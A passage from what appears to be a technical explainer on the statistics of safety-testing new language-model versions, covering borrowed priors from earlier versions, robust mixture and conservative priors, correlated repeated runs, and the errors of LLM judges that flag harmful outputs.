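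| True harm rate | At least 4 harmful outputs in 1,500 runs | At least 10 in 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 7% | 3% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 35% | 54% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 94% | over 99.9% |

With the borrowed prior, a model fails the 5,000-run test at its third harmful output, long before the tenth. A model that passes has produced at most two, fewer than the average of three predicted by the prior, so the check raises no warning. It also raises no warning when the short test ends after 1,370 clean runs. Under the prior, that is the most likely result, with a probability of 53%, but a bad model can produce it too.

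Such checks are also noisy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PPD-CPP*, point out that if old and new data come from the same source, the predictive probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Values near 0 or 1 then arise by chance, so a developer who reduced the borrowing weight each time would often discount good data.

They also criticise a simple method called test-then-pool, in which researchers test whether two data sets differ and, if they find no significant difference, combine them in full. Suppose the developer does this after 1,500 runs, with a 5% significance level. The earlier version produced one harmful output in 10,000 runs. Two harmful outputs from the new version would be a significant difference, but one wouldn't. The developer therefore pools the data if the new version produces zero or one, and the new version passes easily. A model at the limit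 has a 56% chance of passing this way.

Other methods adjust the borrowing weight gradually. The calibrated power prior measures the disagreement S between the old and new data and sets the weight to

1 / (1 + exp(a + b × ln S)),

where the analyst chooses *a* and a positive *b* in advance. The weight is close to 1 when S is near zero and falls as S grows. Like other adaptive methods, it gives no protection against a bad model that happens to produce only clean runs.

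Wang and colleagues' own measure compares individual observations instead of whole data sets, which makes it more stable when the data agree. They derive it for normally distributed outcomes and say that the idea extends to yes-or-no outcomes. For rare harm, almost every comparison between an old run and a new one would be a tie between two harmless runs, so the measure would barely change if the harm rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

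#### Watching something more common than harm

A developer could instead look for a change in a score that varies from run to run. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) give both versions the same prompts and rate each answer from 0 to 1 on a trait such as toxicity. A small neural network learns to tell the two sets of scores apart and bets on the difference. The tester can stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate, and can set a tolerance for changes too small to matter.

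Researchers fine-tuned three small models to remove their safety training and saved ten copies of each along the way. In tests of up to 2,000 samples, they detected even the Llama 3 copies closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Detecting copies that had changed more took fewer samples, often a few hundred. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Most of this sensitivity comes from the detailed scores. If each output were scored only as harmful or not harmful, even the best possible bets would need about 7,000 prompts on average to detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is more than the standard test uses. A change in toxicity scores is a good reason to stop borrowing data, but an unchanged distribution is only weak evidence that the rate of rare harmful outputs has stayed the same.

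A conflict between the borrowed and new data can also come from a change in the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the system by having the judge score items that people have already labelled. A developer who sees a conflict should rule out a change in the judge before attributing the conflict to the model.

### Robust mixture priors

A robust mixture prior, which Schmidli and colleagues proposed for clinical trials in 2014, gives part of its weight to the borrowed prior and the rest to a more cautious one. If the new results conflict with the borrowed prior, weight shifts automatically to the cautious one.

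Suppose each part starts with a weight of 50%. After the new runs, the weight of the borrowed part is

(0.5 × m₁) / (0.5 × m₁ + 0.5 × m₂),

where m₁ is the probability that the borrowed part gave to the observed number of harmful outputs, and m₂ is the probability that the cautious part gave to it. If the cautious part is the flat prior, m₂ is always 1/1,501 for a test of 1,500 runs, because the flat prior treats every number from 0 to 1,500 as equally probable.

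The next table shows the weight of the cautious part after 1,500 runs. The last column shows the weight when the flat prior is replaced with Beta(1, 1,000), which has a mean of about 1 in 1,000.

| Harmful outputs in 1,500 runs | Weight of the cautious part, if flat | Weight of the cautious part, if Beta(1, 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 54% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 67% |
| 8 | 41% | 87% |
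| 9 | 61% | 90% |

The flat part becomes more probable than the borrowed part only once there are nine harmful outputs in 1,500 runs. That rate, 6 in 1,000, is six times the limit. The flat part needs so many because it predicts, on average, about 750 harmful outputs in 1,500 runs, and nearly any small number therefore favours the borrowed part. Even 100 runs without a harmful output reduce the flat part's weight from 50% to 1%.

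Beta(1, 1,000) works much better as the alternative to the borrowed part because it gives realistic harm rates a reasonable probability. It outweighs the borrowed part after the second harmful output. If all the runs are clean, it still has a weight of 44%, so it also affects the conclusion about a model that looks good.

The protection matters most when a bad model produces only clean runs. The next table gives the number of clean runs each prior requires for a pass and the chance that a model at the limit produces that many.

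| Prior | Clean runs needed | Chance for a model at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed prior alone | 1,370 | 25% |
| Half borrowed, half flat | 1,376 | 25% |
| 1% borrowed, 99% flat | 1,743 | 17% |
| Half borrowed, half Beta(1, 1,000) | 1,697 | 18% |
| Beta(1, 1,000) alone | 1,995 | 14% |
| Flat prior alone | 2,994 | 5.0% |

Mixing the borrowed prior equally with the flat prior adds only six runs, so it gives almost no protection. Even putting 99% of the weight on the flat prior saves more than 1,200 runs compared with using the flat prior alone. Someone who saw that mixture described as "99% sceptical" would probably expect a much stricter test.

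Using Beta(1, 1,000) as the cautious part of the prior gives up about half as many runs as using it as the whole prior, and gains a little more than half as much protection. But Beta(1, 1,000) is also favourable, because it gives the new version a 63% probability of being below the limit before it is tested. The developer has to justify this choice as well as the borrowed part.

In a test of 5,000 runs, neither equal mixture changes the verdict. A model with two harmful outputs passes under both, because the posterior probability that its rate of harmful outputs is below the limit is 96.3% if the cautious part is flat and 95.2% if it is Beta(1, 1,000). False passes are therefore as common as with the borrowed prior alone.

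A mixture is more useful for estimating the harm rate of a model that has failed. After nine harmful outputs in 1,500 runs, the borrowed prior alone gives an average estimate of 2.9 in 1,000, less than half the observed rate of 6 in 1,000. The equal mixture with the flat prior gives a more realistic 5.2 in 1,000, although the model fails the test either way.

### Stating only a few beliefs

A Beta prior gives a probability to every possible range of harm rates, but a developer may be able to justify only one or two of them. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, requires only those and fills in the rest with the values that lead to the most pessimistic conclusion.

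*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes the method. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into a few ranges and states how probable each range is. Many priors fit these statements, so the assessor updates all of them with the test results and reports the least favourable answer. As the assessor states more beliefs, the answer approaches the one from an ordinary prior.

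*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing the method and illustrating it on safety-critical systems. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao extended it in 2020 to a system that replaces an older one. Salako and Zhao write in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that this extension supports claims about the new system when evidence suggests that it is "no worse" than the old one. The same idea covers a system that moves to a new environment.

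#### A worked example for two versions

Suppose the developer is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the earlier one, and would be equally confident whatever the earlier version's harm rate is. The flat prior and the earlier runs give a Beta(2, 10,000) distribution for the earlier version's harm rate.

If the new version is no worse than the earlier one, the least favourable case is that their rates are equal, because a lower rate would make the clean runs more probable and so make them stronger evidence that the new version is no worse. If the new version is worse, the least favourable case is a rate exactly at the limit, because that is the bad rate that is hardest to rule out.

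After n clean runs, the probability that the new version is below the limit is then at least

(c × A) / (c × A + (1 − c) × 0.999^n),

where c is the developer's confidence and A is the average chance of n clean runs at the earlier version's harm rate, or about (10,000 / (10,000 + n))². The table also allows for the 0.05% probability that the earlier version itself was at or above the limit.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean runs needed for 95% | Chance for a model at the limit |
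|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,551 | 2.9% |
| 80% | 1,909 | 15% |
| 90% | 930 | 39% |
| 95% | 13 | 99% |

A developer who is only 50% confident needs more runs than with the flat prior, and one who is 95% confident needs hardly any. The developer has to get this confidence from evidence about how often new versions turn out worse, not from the method or the earlier version's runs. Fan and colleagues found that nearly half the changes in their benchmark scores were for the worse.

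Conservative inference is stricter than an ordinary prior with the same starting confidence. When both start with an 82% probability that the new version is below the limit, the borrowed prior needs 1,370 clean runs and conservative inference needs about 1,750. Conservative inference needs more because it assumes that a bad model would be as hard to detect as possible, instead of using the shape of the Beta distribution to determine how bad it would be.

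Salako and Muhammad stress that the method is conservative only relative to a particular claim, so "conservative" here does not mean a guarantee.

For example, suppose a developer was 80% confident before testing that the harm rate was at most 1 in 10,000, and has since seen 2,000 clean runs. Their formula gives a probability of at least 87% that the next 1,000 runs will also be clean. The least favourable prior now puts the other 20% at a harm rate of about 5.4 in 10,000, well below the limit. Higher rates would make harm more likely in the next 1,000 runs, but the 2,000 clean runs have already made those rates less credible. A prior that is cautious for one claim may therefore be too optimistic for another.

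### Comparing the two versions directly

The developer can also run both versions on the same prompts instead of assuming that their harm rates are similar. Results for the old version then carry over only where the new one behaves the same way.

Researchers who test medical AI use this idea to recruit fewer patients. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) reuses the old trial's data for patients whom both models flag as high-risk, and recruits new patients whom only the new model flags. If the two models flag entirely different patients, none of the old data can be reused. *Just Trial Once* (2025) similarly finds that its basic assumptions give no meaningful bounds when a new model produces outputs that did not occur for similar cases in the earlier trial.

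#### Labelling only the disagreements

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, applies the idea to error rates. If two versions give the same answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong, so the question doesn't add to the difference between their error rates. That difference can't exceed the share of questions on which they disagree, which a computer can measure without human labels.

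His method, DISCERN, has two stages. If the disagreement rate is clearly below the tolerance, the update passes without any labels. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and each label is weighted by the inverse of that disagreement's chance of being chosen. The method stays valid no matter when the tester stops, as long as the decision to label a case doesn't depend on its outcome. For example, labelling an answer because a user complained about it would invalidate the result.

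Balachandran tested 715 pairs of classifiers and 70 pairs of small language models fine-tuned to classify text. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 56% of the harmless updates in the main experiment needed no labels. Harmless updates with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 if people labelled randomly chosen questions. DISCERN detected 98.6% of the deliberately harmful updates that reduced accuracy by at least 2 points, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

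These savings don't transfer to a harm limit of 1 in 1,000, because a tolerance of 1 percentage point is ten times that limit. Balachandran's guarantees also exclude open-ended text scored by a judge, and two versions of a chatbot rarely write exactly the same answer.

The developer could compare verdicts instead of answers, but then the judge has to assess every run, and rare differences are as hard to rule out as rare harm. If the earlier version's rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the new version stays below the limit if its rate is higher by less than 9 in 10,000. Showing this with a 5% error probability takes 3,328 prompts on which the new version never produces harm that the earlier one avoids. If the developer instead uses the 95% upper bound on the earlier rate, 4.7 in 10,000, it takes about 5,700 prompts, and the error probabilities of the bound and the test can add up to 10%. The standard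 test needs fewer prompts and no runs of the earlier version.

#### Using a cheap judge to choose what people label

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) proposes SOLD, a method for deciding whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it, or left it unchanged within a tolerance. A language model first predicts the outcome for every prompt. People then label one prompt at a time, and their labels correct the model's predictions. The method also uses the predictions to choose which prompts people label.

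Zhou and colleagues show that having people label the prompts about which the judge is least certain can slow the test down. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered a prompt correctly. If the judge is wrong, the error is large, and a method that rarely checks such prompts has to give each one a lot of weight when it does. To guard against such a heavily weighted error, the method must bet cautiously on every prompt, so it gathers evidence slowly. SOLD therefore labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the outcome could fall below the prediction.

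In the hardest simulated case, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels the uncertainty-based method needed from 1,426 to 2,743. SOLD needed 518 labels with the more accurate judge. This matters for safety testing because developers need to find harmful outputs that the judge classifies as clean with high confidence.

The table compares SOLD with random labelling and DISCERN. EVOUNA is a collection of factual questions with answers from five systems, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test. Each figure is an average over several updates or settings.

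| Test | Labels needed by random labelling, relative to SOLD | Labels needed by DISCERN, relative to SOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 2.45 times | 2.88 times |
| EVOUNA | 2.39 times | 2.59 times |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.41 times | 6.65 times |

DISCERN did slightly worse than random labelling in this comparison, although it did far better in Balachandran's own. The difference may arise partly because many of his updates hardly changed the model's answers, while the systems compared in EVOUNA gave identical answers to at most 10% of the questions, which left DISCERN few to skip.

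These tests all measured accuracy, with tolerances of 2 to 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 9 in 10,000 and free-text answers, SOLD's rule for safe bets would require about 4,100 labels from a large pool of prompts. It would require that many even if the judge correctly predicted that no verdict would change, because the labels are needed to check that the judge hasn't missed a rare failure.

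*When can old evaluations certify a new model?* (Mondal, Banik and colleagues, 2026) addresses a question closer to the standard test. Zhou and colleagues describe the paper as testing the new model's absolute risk, whereas SOLD and DISCERN test only the change from the old version. The paper's subtitle, *Label-efficient release decisions under evaluator drift*, indicates that it also deals with judges that change over time.

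### Safeguards that work without detecting a conflict

The new runs seldom reveal a misleading prior in time, so the developer should limit in advance how much the prior can distort the result. Three simple rules help, and none requires a new statistical model.

#### A minimum number of new runs

The developer can require a minimum number of runs of the new version, however good the earlier results were. Fan and colleagues similarly advise measuring again after every material release. The minimum should depend on how high a rate of harmful outputs the new runs must detect without help from the prior. If a single harmful output fails the model, the following numbers of runs limit the chance of a false pass to 5%.

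| Harm rate that the new runs must catch | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 299 |
| 5 times the limit | 598 |
| Twice the limit | 1,497 |
| At the limit | 2,995 |

Requiring at least 300 runs would protect against a disastrous change between versions while adding little testing. It wouldn't protect against a model that produces harmful outputs at twice the limit, because such a model would still produce 300 clean runs 55% of the time. Requiring at least 2,995 runs would cancel the reduction in testing that comes from borrowing data.

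#### A cap on borrowing

Any cap on how much the earlier results count should apply to the number of borrowed runs, because the effect of a fixed weight depends on how many earlier runs there are. In the running example, a cap of 1,800 borrowed runs corresponds to a weight of 0.18, and a clean test then needs about 1,530 new runs.

The cap and the minimum protect against different mistakes. With only a cap, the test may still be very short if the developer later changes the prior in some other way, for example by assuming that the new version has improved. A minimum doesn't prevent the prior from letting a longer test pass despite more harmful outputs, as the borrowed prior does with a second one in 5,000 runs.

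#### The weight at which the verdict flips

After the test, the developer can report the smallest borrowing weight that would still give a pass. In the earlier example, with two harmful outputs in 5,000 runs, this weight was about 0.15. A reader who would give the results from earlier versions less weight than that should reject the verdict. The next table gives the smallest passing weight for tests with no harmful outputs.

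| Clean runs of the new version | Smallest weight that gives a pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.12 |
| 2,500 | 0.06 |
| 2,994 | 0 |

Every 500 clean runs reduce the weight that the earlier version's data need for the model to pass by about 0.06. A developer who planned to use a weight of 0.2 and stopped after 1,370 clean runs has no margin, because the model would not pass with any lower weight. Another 630 clean runs would let the model pass with a weight of 0.12, so it would still pass if a reader trusted the earlier version only 60% as much as the developer did.

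## What if runs are correlated or the judge makes mistakes?

Nearly all the figures so far assume that the runs are independent and that the judge is always right. If either assumption is wrong, 5,000 clean runs can be much weaker evidence than they appear, and a harmless model can fail the test.

### Running the same prompts repeatedly

Suppose a developer has only 500 prompts and runs each ten times. Some prompts are riskier than others, so runs of the same prompt tend to get the same verdict. The within-prompt correlation measures this tendency. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines such a correlation as the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups, here the prompts. It is 0 if all prompts are equally risky and 1 if all runs of any given prompt get the same verdict.

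The usual correction, which Kish introduced for surveys in 1965, divides the number of runs by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation. With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 5,000 runs are worth about 1,350 independent ones. If all of them were clean, the posterior probability that the harm rate is below the limit would be about 74% instead of 99.3%.

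Repeating each prompt more times hardly helps. By the same formula, the runs of one prompt count as at most 1/ρ independent runs, so 500 prompts with a correlation of 0.3 count as at most 1,667 independent runs, even if the developer runs each prompt a thousand times.

A correlation of 0.3 is not unusually high. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, ran each prompt 20 times and measured a correlation of 0.258, which made its 2,400 runs equivalent to 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a set of programming tasks. At those correlations, the developer's 5,000 runs would be equivalent to between about 520 and 790 independent runs.

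The problem is worst at temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats itself. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 6,750 runs of 225 short scenarios. Treating these runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so the repeats added almost no information. None of these three studies measured harmful outputs, so a developer can't simply adopt their correlations.

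Results from different prompts can also be correlated. If a developer writes 200 templates and makes 25 variants of each, a correlation of only 0.1 within templates gives a design effect of 3.4, so the 5,000 runs provide about as much information as 1,470 independent runs.

Reusing prompts is less of a problem when comparing two versions, because differences between prompts affect both versions. *Who Gets Named* warns that applying the design effect to such a comparison would adjust it in the wrong direction.

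### Why the formula is rough for rare harm

Kaur calls the design effect a first-order heuristic. It describes how much correlation between runs increases the variance of an estimate, but a safety test depends on the probability of seeing no harmful outputs, or only one. She recommends letting the risk vary between prompts and modelling the number of harmful outputs with a beta-binomial distribution.

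The next table does this for 500 prompts with ten runs each. In every row the model's harm rate is exactly the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the rows differ only in how the risk is spread across prompts.

| How the risk is spread | Within-prompt correlation | Chance of 5,000 clean runs | Equivalent independent runs | Chance of passing the standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally over all prompts | 0 | 0.7% | 5,000 | 4.0% |
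| According to a Beta distribution | 0.3 | 12% | 2,160 | 23% |
| One prompt in 300 produces harm in 30% of runs | 0.3 | 20% | 1,620 | 24% |
| One prompt in 1,000 always produces harm | 1 | 61% | 500 | 61% |

The two middle rows have the same correlation but are worth different numbers of independent runs, and both are worth more than the formula's 1,350. When a test produces no harmful outputs, the formula always somewhat understates the number of independent runs it is worth, provided the correlation is right. But such a test provides no information about the correlation. A developer who assumes a correlation of 0.3 when the harm comes from a few prompts that always trigger it will credit the test with 1,350 independent runs when it is worth 500.

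In that last case, the nine runs of a prompt after the first add no new information. A test of 5,000 different prompts would catch a model at the limit 96% of the time, but a test of 500 would miss it more than half the time.

A developer who doesn't know the correlation can count prompts instead of runs. If 500 randomly drawn prompts produce no harmful output, the harm rate is below about 6 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, however strongly the runs are correlated. Lowering this bound to 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 such prompts, and one run of each is enough.

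Reports of such tests need to give both the number of flagged prompts and the number of flagged responses. Kaur describes a published evaluation that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with at least one flagged response. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive responses, however, and the published results omit the number of flagged responses, which could be anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640.

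### How risk varies between prompts

Repeated runs are still useful because they show which prompts are risky and how much the risk varies between prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. He ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, as a typical benchmark might, and then 100 times. For every model, more prompts failed at least once in the longer test.

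This is expected, because a prompt that produces a failure in 5% of runs has an 86% chance of producing none in three runs and less than a 1% chance of producing none in 100. Models that scored similarly in the short test also differed more clearly in the long one.

Broadwater found that estimates stabilized after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. But those estimates are of the failure rate on his 90 prompts, and a sample that small can easily miss the rare prompts that cause harm in the whole test distribution. He also assumes, as an approximation, that repeated runs are independent, and warns that correlation would make his uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

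*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta distribution to describe how risk varies between prompts. The distribution's first parameter is typically below 1, which means risks vary widely and many are close to zero. The estimates of the distribution become more precise with more prompts.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a lower bound on how many times a user can run a given prompt before the first unsafe output. They note that a harm with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in ten runs of a prompt, so a predictor trained on such runs may wrongly treat the prompt as safe. Runs may also be correlated, because a chatbot asked to regenerate an answer may be influenced by its previous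 ones. The bound stays valid whatever the dependence between runs of one prompt, but it requires the prompts to be drawn independently.

### When independence is only probable

Runs can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to the prompts. For example, a fault in the test software might affect hundreds of runs in a row. Reliability engineers have studied what happens when a tester thinks the runs are probably independent but isn't sure.

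*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* uses a model with two unknowns, the failure rate p and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals p, the runs are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts. The probability that n runs are all clean is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ) × p / (1 − p))^(n−1).

If the runs are independent, a model at the limit has a 0.7% chance of producing 5,000 clean runs. The chance rises to 61% when λ is 0.9, which means that harmful outputs come in bursts of ten on average. When λ is 1, the chance is 99.9% however long the test lasts.

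The paper combines this model with conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior that fits the tester's stated beliefs. Salako and Zhao later extended the analysis to testers with weaker beliefs. To apply their result to the running example, suppose the developer is 80% confident before testing that the harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The table shows the lowest probability, after a series of clean runs, that the rate is below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

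| Clean runs | Runs certainly independent | 1% chance of positive correlation | 5% chance of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97% | 85% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 35% | 10% |

With any doubt about independence, confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. With a 5% doubt, it never reaches the 95% that the standard test requires.

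More clean runs can make a developer less confident, because they may be a sign that the test can't reveal harm. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of producing 50,000 clean runs, whereas a test that can't reveal harm produces them almost every time. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy, errors in generating the test cases, and a faulty check that misses failures.

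Even a small doubt about independence can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tester is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. If they allow a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

Two things prevent the collapse. One is a belief that the system may have no faults at all. Such a system would also produce endless clean runs, so confidence levels off instead of falling. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 5% chance of correlation, it levels off at about 93%. That belief can be reasonable for a simple protection system in a nuclear power station. Salako and Zhao reject it for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, and it is no easier to defend for a large language model.

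The other is a failure, because a single harmful output among thousands of clean runs shows that the runs aren't perfectly correlated, so confidence can eventually approach 100%. Getting there takes many more clean runs, and more still if the failures came one after another. If the tester strongly doubted independence at the start, confidence may not approach 100% even then.

These are worst cases. Separate runs of a language model usually share no memory, so perfect correlation would have to come from the test itself. A developer can check for one such fault, a judge that passes everything, by mixing known harmful outputs into those it receives. Even if the judge flags them, the prompts could still be too easy.

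### False alarms

A judge can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless output (a false alarm) or pass a harmful one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. If the harm rate is p, the share of outputs it flags is

sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p).

When harm is rare, the second term easily dominates. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) simulated this for medical tests with true rates as low as 1 in 1,000, and found that false alarms cause most of the error at low rates.

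Even a judge that wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs produces five false flags on average in 5,000 runs. A completely harmless model then looks the same as a model at the limit and fails the standard test about 96% of the time.

A developer could try to subtract the false alarms. The standard correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives for failure rates, is

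estimated harm rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

With a sensitivity of 80%, seven flags in 5,000 runs give an estimated rate of 5 in 10,000, and three flags give minus 5 in 10,000. A harmless model could easily produce either number of flags. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticises the correction because it often gives negative rates and treats the test's error rates as known, when researchers have only estimated them.

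#### Putting the judge's errors into the posterior

A Bayesian analysis avoids both problems. The developer runs the judge on outputs that people have confirmed are harmless, and uses the number of false alarms to give the false-alarm rate a Beta distribution. Averaging over that distribution gives the posterior for the harm rate. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) derives such a posterior for disease tests.

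The table shows the effect on the standard test if the judge catches every harmful output and has a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. Both unknown rates have flat priors.

| What the developer knows about false alarms | Flags allowed in 5,000 runs | Chance that a harmless model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so every flag counts as harm | 1 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs | 2 | 12% |
| 10 in 10,000 harmless outputs | 3 | 27% |
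| The exact rate | 3 | 27% |

Even if the judge's error rates are known exactly, the test still doesn't work, because the number of false alarms varies too much by chance. An early survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had a milder form of this problem, since its false-positive rate was a third of the measured rate, while in the standard test it is as large as the limit. About 1.5% of people in the survey tested positive, and the antibody test's measured false-positive rate was 0.5%. The posterior for prevalence in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation* has a second peak at zero, and *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites a reanalysis with a range from 0% to 2.1%.

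#### Reviewing the flags

A developer can handle the judge's false alarms by having people check every flag. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) notes that an independent second test for everyone who tests positive would remove almost all false positives. Only a handful of 5,000 runs are flagged, so people can check them all with little effort. If the reviewers wrongly confirm one false alarm in 20, a harmless model passes about 97% of the time.

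The review should happen before any decision to stop. Under the predictive rule with a 5% cutoff, one harmful output by run 1,117 ends the test, and this judge has a 67% chance of raising a false alarm by then.

Asking the same judge again adds little information, because a judge that misreads an output once will probably misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten verdicts from one model on the same item gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts.

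### Missed harms

A judge that misses harmful outputs makes a model look safer than it is, and reviewing the flagged outputs can't correct this because the missed ones were never flagged. If the judge misses 20% of harmful outputs, a model at the limit gets flagged in 0.8 runs per 1,000 instead of 1, and the zero-harm test needs 3,744 clean runs instead of 2,995. If the judge misses half, the test needs 5,990.

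If the developer doesn't adjust the standard test, a judge that misses 20% of harmful outputs raises the false-pass rate at the limit from 4.0% to 9.1%.

The developer needs more clean runs when the judge's sensitivity is uncertain. If the developer tries the judge on 50 known harmful outputs and it flags 40, then with flat priors for both the sensitivity and the harm rate, the developer needs about 3,850 clean runs to reach a 95% posterior probability that the harm rate is below the limit. If the judge flags 8 out of 10, the same proportion, the developer needs about 4,350.

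Collecting the known harmful outputs is harder than the calculation, because the model under test seldom produces any. Checking a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed won't find many either. If people check 500 of them and find no harm, up to 6 in 1,000 could still be harmful. A developer can get examples from a less safe model or from deliberate attacks, but the judge may recognise those more or less often than it recognises harm in ordinary runs.

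### Changing the judge between versions

Judge errors also affect borrowing. If the judge found one harmful output in the earlier version's 10,000 runs but caught only a fifth of harmful outputs, a judge that caught nearly all of them would find about five in the same runs.

With a borrowing weight of 0.2, the prior would then be Beta(2, 2,000) instead of Beta(1.2, 2,000.8). Before any testing, the probability that the new version is below the limit would fall from 82% to 59%, and the version would need about 2,740 clean runs to pass instead of 1,370. A developer who combined the old count with the new judge's verdicts would mistakenly require only half as many clean runs as needed.

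To make the counts comparable again, the new judge has to rescore all 10,000 stored outputs, including those the old judge passed, which would contain any harm it missed.

Changing the definition of harm has the same effect as changing the judge. Broadwater applied three definitions to the same 9,000 outputs from each of two models. When only harmful outputs counted as failures, Gemma 3N E4B failed 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. When answers that should have been refusals also counted, it failed 11.4 times as often. Counting gibberish as well, which GPT-OSS-20B produced fairly often, reduced the ratio to 2.5.

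A judge's error rates can depend on which model's outputs it assesses, so using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well two judges recognised correct answers from two small models, using a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3 12B's. Correcting both models' results with the same estimated error rates could make the less accurate model look clearly better.

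The same caution applies to formal guarantees of a judge's accuracy. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) give a method for bounding how often a safety judge is wrong. The bound holds only for a fixed model, system prompt and distribution of prompts. They say that developers must recompute it after a change that alters the distribution, so each new version would need a new bound. For a harm limit of 1 in 1,000, the bound would also have to be well below 1 in 1,000.

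A developer who borrows data from an earlier version should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each version. If the judge misses 20% of harmful outputs from the old version and 50% from the new one, the new version will appear to produce harmful outputs less often even if it produces them 1.5 times as often.
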